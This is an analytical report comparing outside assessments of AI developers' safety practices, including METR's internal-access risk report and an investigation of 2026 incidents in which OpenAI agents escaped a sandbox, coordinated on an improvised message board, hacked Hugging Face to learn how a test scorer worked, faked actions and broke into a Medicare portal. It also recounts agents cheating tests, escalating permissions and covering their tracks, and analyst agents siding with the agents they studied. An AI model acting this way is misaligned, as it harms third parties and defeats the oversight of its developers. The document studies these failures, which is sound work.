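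Removing the Information Sharing domain lowers the three leaders' scores by 0.12 to 0.15 points each and leaves the order of all nine companies unchanged, so disclosure appears to make little difference. Some of what this domain rewards isn't closely related to safety. A company gets credit for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company might reasonably decline to sign the statement.

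But disclosure also earns marks in the other five domains, so removing one domain doesn't correct for this. The Safety Frameworks domain covers only published documents. One Risk Assessment indicator is how openly a company explains its methods for drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. How a company labels a result can also matter. Anthropic and Z.ai both reported scores on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model finds flaws in real software. Anthropic presented its score as part of an assessment of cyber risk, while Z.ai presented its score as a measure of what its model could do, which the institute noted was unrelated to risk assessment.

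Current Harms is a more useful comparison, because outsiders can run benchmarks and record incidents without a company's help. In that domain, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and three steps above Meta's D-. In Risk Assessment, which depends mostly on what companies publish about their tests, both Chinese companies got an F while the three leaders got a C+. The gap between Alibaba Cloud and OpenAI is 0.3 points in Current Harms and 2.3 in Risk Assessment.

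Disclosure probably explains part of the larger gap, but not all of it. A model can behave well on everyday safety benchmarks even if its developer has never checked whether it could help someone build a weapon. Current Harms also measures more than behaviour, since it includes lawsuits and news reports, which are probably more common for companies with many users in the United States.

Disclosure can also bring criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests fitted in with its internal use of models, and it acknowledged that the outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. No other company received this recommendation, though some may well do the same as OpenAI. A company that expects to be criticized for answering a survey question has a reason not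 to answer it.

### Checklists that count silence as a zero

The index lets each reviewer decide what a gap in the evidence means. When assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. A checklist with a fixed rule avoids this discretion, but it can still produce strange results.

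The most detailed example is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing their models, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so the results are now out of date. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was a little over half.

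A company got a point if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and no point if the documents were inadequate or the team found none. The team ignored leaks and news reports for fairness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish".

The indicators on protecting model weights show how much the rule matters. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for them. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores it reports fit 17%.) Microsoft scored 22 out of 30 overall and Meta scored 20. Microsoft got two of the three points for protecting weights and Meta got none, so the whole difference between their totals comes from what they published about security. Wang and colleagues accept that being completely open about security could weaken it. They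 also observe that at least one company met each of these indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

The checklist is less consistent about indicators that don't apply to a company. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, yet they got all four points for labelling such content. Without these four indicators, a score of 11 out of 30 (37%) would drop to 7 out of 26 (27%). By contrast, companies that hardly develop models got zeros for failing to document how they protect model weights, although the team suggests that this commitment was a poor fit for them.

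A yes-or-no checklist also leaves no way to weigh good conduct against bad. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index, who had later evidence and could consider all of it, called Meta "notorious" for problems with children's safety and cited a jury finding of $375 million. The reviewer's approach seems better suited to judging a company as a whole, but outsiders can verify the checklist scores more easily because Wang and colleagues published a justification for each one.

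The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), also gives a zero when a developer discloses nothing. It covers topics such as the data and computing power behind a model, the model's risks, and how people use it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gives DeepSeek a zero for not disclosing its main public sources of training data. DeepSeek got another zero for not naming the program it uses to collect web pages, although it had said that it respected websites' rules about automated collection.

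| Method | What it measures | What happens when a company publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices as a whole | Each reviewer decides, and the grade is usually low |
| White House commitments study | Public evidence that a company kept its promises | Zero, even if it kept them privately |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Openness | Zero, which is correct because the company was not open |

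Neither the transparency index nor the White House study measures how safe a company is. A zero is a sound measurement in the index but a more doubtful one in the study, where a reader could easily take "no public evidence" to mean "broken promise".

Another possible check on the AI Safety Index is SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ranking in July 2026. The two rankings aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute based its Safety Frameworks indicators on SaferAI's and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between the rankings would therefore show mainly that different people had read similar evidence in the same way, while disagreement would most likely mean that the graders had different priorities. Neither result would show whether the companies follow their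 frameworks.

### The weakened pledges to pause

The reviewers' most serious complaint about the leading companies was that the companies had broken their promises. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and one reviewer found that Meta had also backtracked.

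Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism, perhaps because its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had been the most detailed. Anthropic had committed to pausing by itself if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy also now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

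As Semafor's title suggests, the reason was competition. The usual argument for such a condition is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful developers will build the same dangerous systems. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar position in June 2026, when they endorsed the option to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute points out that this option would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

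The reviewers replied that if every company waits for the others, the strictest safeguards may never apply to anyone. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the index, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accuses companies of planning to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

The competitive argument is a reasonable objection to an unconditional pledge, but it doesn't justify failing to state which test result would make a company stop, how far ahead of its rivals it would have to be, and who would decide. The institute found that the June proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

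The frameworks themselves are not much more precise. The companies do not agree on how large a harm they are trying to prevent. A framework that Anthropic maintains alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy refers to more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion of damage, and xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. OpenAI sets its level at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, and Google DeepMind gives no figure. Most of the thresholds for stronger safeguards describe what a model can do, so the company itself judges whether a particular model meets them.

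The weakened pledges are harder to interpret as evidence of a company's safety posture. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old pledge was misleading, and removing it made the public record more accurate without making the company less safe. If it would have paused, it has become less ready to act on a warning. The published policy is the same in both cases. The change still counts somewhat against the company, because a developer that still intended to pause would have had less reason to remove the promise.

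Grading companies on their promises also gives them a reason to promise less, because a developer that never promised to pause can't lose marks for withdrawing the promise. The reviewers limited this effect by still giving Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, a B-, and giving DeepSeek an F for having none. But they had to judge all nine companies largely by what they had written. Finding out whether a company would act on its own thresholds would require seeing what its staff did when a model came close to one.

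## METR's assessment of four developers with internal access

METR had internal access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, whereas the reviewers for the AI Safety Index had to judge these and other companies from the outside. METR called its own exercise a pilot.

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Most of its funding comes from donations. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from the employees of frontier developers. But it still needs the companies' cooperation. They give it a large amount of free model use, and it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's agreement.

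### Why METR assessed companies over a period

Outside testers usually examine a model shortly before its public release, which is a sensible time to look for dangers from its future users, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack. METR instead studied the danger that agents working inside a company might act against the company's wishes. This danger begins when staff first put a model to work, perhaps long before release, and exists even if the company never releases the model.

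METR's *Progress Report* (November 2025) proposed assessing each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combining the results into reports on the whole industry. The idea grew out of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had also considered the risk from models that might soon follow. For the pilot, METR asked what agents inside the four companies could have done between 16 February and 16 March 2026, given the models and safeguards then in use.

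Assessing the whole company avoids some of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the wider scope and deeper access also let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

The disadvantage is that the result goes out of date. METR's best-known research, as Business Standard describes it, found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months over six years. A statement about what agents could do in March may be wrong by autumn, so such an assessment is much more useful if someone repeats it.

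### Who chose the evidence

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons through a problem). METR chose how to test the models, but each company identified which were its most capable, and METR would probably have struggled to discover a stronger, undisclosed one.

The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR could request whatever it thought relevant, but the companies wrote the answers. METR knew more about Anthropic than the other three because one of its researchers had spent some weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately, and METR used some of the findings in its report.

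METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could remove details or have METR anonymize them. Until it approved that information for publication, the company could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not tell the public.

The companies had less control over the final report, which METR wrote. They had no right to approve it, unlike in some of METR's earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

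METR says in a redaction statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and calls this a subjective judgement. It acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and says it didn't mention these removals individually because they didn't affect its view of the risk.

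### Means, motive and opportunity

The report's central question is whether AI agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent assigned to a coding job might start extra copies of itself on the company's servers and leave them running. METR split the question into whether the agents had the means to do this, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. If any one of these were clearly missing, the danger would be small.

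To study the means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from breaking into METR's own computer systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also used the companies' accounts of how their agents worked. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents recreated some programs that would take a person weeks.

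The agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an opponent would do. A rogue deployment would need these skills once people started looking for it, which helps explain why METR's answer depends on the deployment's size and durability.

The evidence about motive came mainly from real misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, the report includes 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, for instance by breaking out of a test environment, giving itself extra permissions, inventing results or covering its tracks. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes two examples. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to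 erase evidence of how it had reached its answer. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its assignment even though the programmer had told it not to cheat.

METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The motive it found is fairly modest, because an agent that cheats to complete its current task might start an unauthorised process if that helped, but would have little reason to keep it running afterwards.

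As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Futurism quotes METR's more exact statement that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

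The reassuring part of this conclusion assumes that the company investigates and treats the problem as urgent. Its agents' limitations would protect it less if it missed the first signs or was reluctant to interrupt its work. METR's finding is mostly about ability, and a company's readiness to act is still as hard to judge as it was for the index's reviewers.

### How METR selected the incidents

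Some of the incidents were already public, in system cards and similar documents. The companies reported others to METR privately, and the rest were cases of cheating that METR saw in its own challenges and evaluations. METR charted each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed and how much it did to avoid detection.

The count of 44 incidents is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. It includes only cases that somebody noticed, recorded and chose to share, and nobody has published how many tasks they came from. A developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents, and a candid developer will report more of them, so comparing companies by incident count could make the most careful company look the worst.

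A few well-documented cases are enough to show that agents sometimes deceive their users, however METR found those cases. Showing that agents do this routinely requires some idea of how often it happens. METR's own tests are better evidence for that, because METR knew how many runs there had been and found cheating among the apparently successful runs on long tasks. But those tasks were designed to be hard, and agents may cheat less on ordinary work.

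Selection is the biggest problem for the claim that no agent was known to have made a serious attempt to gain lasting power. The lack of known cases is good evidence only if the companies would have detected such attempts and told METR. METR had made a similar point in 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that it would be more convincing if Anthropic said it had found none.

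METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave. This seems reasonable, since models can recognise tests, but it made METR's argument rely more on the companies' own records.

### The 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR had tried much of this method on Anthropic the year before. On 28 October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Their argument, which resembles METR's later one, was that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable for very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex work, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

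Anthropic removed some passages from the public version. It gave METR both versions and asked it to comment publicly on the removals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges them by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.
- Balance: whether the removals weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness.
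- Materiality: whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the removals were small. They covered technical details about training data, training methods, internal research and differences between models, and Anthropic had marked each removal in the text. METR accepted that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

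METR thought one group of removals did matter. Anthropic had left out its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, and that the slightly newer Opus 4.1 was similar to Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final version stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, and it added some details about the two Opus models. METR thought it appropriate to keep the rest private.

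METR also states in the review that it relied on private information when it agreed that the low-risk conclusion applied to Opus 4.1, so readers know which conclusion depends on trust in METR.

METR's scrutiny also changed the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published one lists nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought Anthropic was too confident on some points. In particular, it suspected that Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without this showing in its written reasoning.

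### What happened when METR checked an answer

The 2025 review is also the best available evidence of how far an assessor can rely on a company's answers. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for it to confirm or deny with a short explanation. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities.

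Anthropic first told METR that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. After METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

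Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR. Anthropic's first answer may have been careless, or the people who wrote it may not have known every detail of the training. Either explanation is almost as worrying for an outsider as dishonesty, because it means an honest company can give a wrong answer about its own model, and METR discovered this one only by asking again.

METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not substantially contradict the official answers. An interview with one person, possibly a volunteer, is a very weak check. METR also couldn't directly verify the estimates of effective compute or publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

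The Frontier Risk Report relies on company statements about similar matters. METR's evidence that people can monitor agents by reading their reasoning includes the companies' assurance that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. After what happened in 2025, this assurance deserves some weight, though probably less than a result METR produced itself. It also covers only intentional training, so ordinary training may have had the same effect by accident.

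### What a redaction statement can tell the reader

METR used the method again in March 2026 to review Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of another Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its view had changed.

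The terms of later reviews varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether. The next month, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an agreement that allowed Anthropic only to remove non-public information.

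| Publication | What the companies could do to METR's text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing in the review, and METR identified the removals from Anthropic's own report that mattered |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company could remove its own non-public information but could not veto the report | Nothing else important was missing, except where noted |
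| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic could remove any part or veto the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes without altering its conclusions |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | The review describes every removal that was important to its conclusions |

Anthropic had more formal power over the October 2026 review than the four companies had over the Frontier Risk Report five months earlier. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they made their agreement before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and that they expected later work to follow different rules.

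A redaction statement is most informative when the assessor is free to give an unfavourable one, because readers learn nothing from a statement that is reassuring every time. METR appears to have given an unfavourable one in its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as disclosing that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were removed.

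Even a truthful statement covers only material that the company showed the assessor and then kept out of the published version. This leaves a large gap, because the assessor doesn't know what is in the material the company never handed over. To close the gap, an assessor would need to search the company's records or question its staff freely. METR tried to question staff freely in 2025 and reached one person.

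### How far to trust the Frontier Risk Report

The four companies took part voluntarily, and they have the four highest overall scores in the AI Safety Index. Taking part may partly explain those scores, since the index gives credit for outside testing. xAI and DeepSeek, which both got an F, don't appear in METR's report. The report therefore doesn't describe the industry as a whole, since companies that did not take part might have weaker safeguards, less capable agents, or both.

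The option to leave silently makes this harder to correct for. Suppose METR had started with 20 companies, ten of which had serious problems, and that five of those ten stayed, along with nine of the other ten. The report would cover 14 companies, of which 36% had serious problems, compared with 50% of the original group. Readers could treat the six departures as a warning if they knew about them, but under the pilot's terms they wouldn't. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, though Amazon is not in the report. The listing may well refer to separate work, but a reader of the report can't tell.

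METR relies on good relationships with the companies and acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It was reluctant to contest removals unless they seemed important, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. A commenter on METR's summary objected that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

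METR also chose not to rank the companies and tried not to invite comparisons between them. This may have made it easier for the companies to share bad news, but it limits what readers can learn about any one company's safety posture. A business customer deciding between Google and OpenAI would get little help from the report. The AI Safety Index does rank companies, but without the inside access METR had. METR's report also concentrates on agents that act against their developers' wishes, so it does not assess how well a company prevents criminals from misusing its products.

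Finally, outsiders can't repeat METR's tests on the internal models or read the private reports to check whether METR summarised them fairly.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these limits. It points out that the pilot gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. It does not claim that the pilot could hold companies firmly to account, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

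This reply is more convincing for the finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments than for the finding that they could not make one robust. None of the companies had an obvious interest in METR reporting the first finding, and the pressures METR describes would tend to soften it. METR's own tests of the relevant abilities strongly support the second finding, but METR also relied on the companies' descriptions of their safeguards and on the absence of worse incidents. A company that overrated its own monitoring could have passed that mistake on to METR without either of them noticing.

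METR has since shown that it will disagree with a company in public. In its November review, METR accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. On 24 November, its website's description of its work mentioned no second round, and searches have found no second report. METR had plenty of other work, including investigating the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. In November it became one of four assessors to sign agreements with OpenAI, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It may also have been short of staff, since Business Standard notes that Barnes had complained of difficulty hiring enough researchers. The reassuring finding about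 robust deployments still applies only to February and March 2026, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

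## The incidents of summer 2026 and how they came to light

About four months after the period METR assessed, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. By the time California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed attacks by their own models, according to the Turkish news report *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* from TRT Haber. Outsiders could now compare earlier claims about safeguards with some known failures, although most of the details still came from the developers.

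### What the agents did

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into software through a specific flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sealed-off computing environment, or sandbox, to contain them. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents got out of the sandbox, found login credentials exposed on the internet, and used them against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

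A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got past several blocks and retrieved public and non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

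Less is known about the other developers' incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Meta has said that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an NPR story that gives no details. A Ukrainian article, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's breaches in April, so its account should be read with some caution.

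| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told others | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | An Australian agency on 10 September | The Australian government, on 23 September |
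| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Not stated | The public on 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Meta |
| Google and three companies | May | Not stated | Not stated | Google |

### How long it took to notice and to tell

The usual figure for the Medicare delay is 84 days, counted from 18 June to 10 September. That count mixes two time zones, because it was already early on 19 June in Canberra when the breach took place. By Canberra time the delay was 83 days.

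According to parliamentary documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company therefore took at most 54 days to notice it, and then at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating before it gave a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports.

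The Australian government also caused some delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it with its own agents. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. At Anthropic, three to four months passed between the earliest breach and the public disclosure. Without knowing when Anthropic discovered the breaches, an outsider can't tell whether it was slow to notice them or slow to report them.

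### Containment, detection and candour

An incident can reveal that a safeguard failed, how quickly the developer noticed, and how candidly it reported the failure. A developer can do badly on one of these and well on another, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI's containment failed badly, and there had been warnings. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in shared software, which gradually became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared software had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its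 cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board.

Detection was also poor, although some of the alarms worked. Staff saw the warnings but underestimated them, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered. Better monitoring software would not have stopped the test if the on-call decision had been the same. According to software developer Simon Willison's account of OpenAI's own presentation of the events (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

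OpenAI did much better on candour. It admitted its role within a day, brought in outside investigators, and published the list of missed warnings in late August. Outsiders could hardly have learned about the on-call decision of 27 June otherwise.

However, OpenAI's quick admission is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. It would probably have identified OpenAI soon, so even a secretive company might have confessed. OpenAI's disclosure of the missed warnings is better evidence, because Hugging Face had no way of finding them.

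OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach late, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, which was a poor way to notify a government. But nobody in Australia had noticed the breach, and OpenAI could have kept quiet, so its decision to disclose is some evidence of honesty. That evidence is rather weaker than it would have been in June, because California had announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and the company had reason to expect that the breach would come out.

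### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000.

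The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The motive was mostly to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited. The benchmark's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. The agents could produce the answers by other means, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face chiefly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't perform the check they expected.

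The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. They thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and stayed out, according to the discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out that they had missed better fakes.

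#### How complete was the evidence?

The original plan was for a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a much simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit. They had at first thought "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

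Wijk and colleagues also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although missing passages reduced the share they could see to a little over 90%. This test is better than taking a company's word that it has handed everything over, but it isn't fully independent. OpenAI supplied both sets of data, and agents had gained enough control of the system to alter the board before OpenAI copied it, though the investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so.

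#### AI agents as analysts

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made some serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, as an analyst, it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analyst agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators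 did not catch the analyst agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and say they understand this incident less well than they would a simpler one.

#### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the scope, which covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response and its planned remedies. It also excluded the misbehaviour in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and how training had produced such behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

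OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In their redaction statement, they say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

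A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, and thought the law should perhaps require this after serious incidents. METR has asked for similar access on a voluntary basis. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's proposal includes letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse the training data, neither of which happened here.

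### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports agree on the main events and on the research model's leading role. Their agreement is only modest evidence that their account is accurate, because both rely on OpenAI's records.

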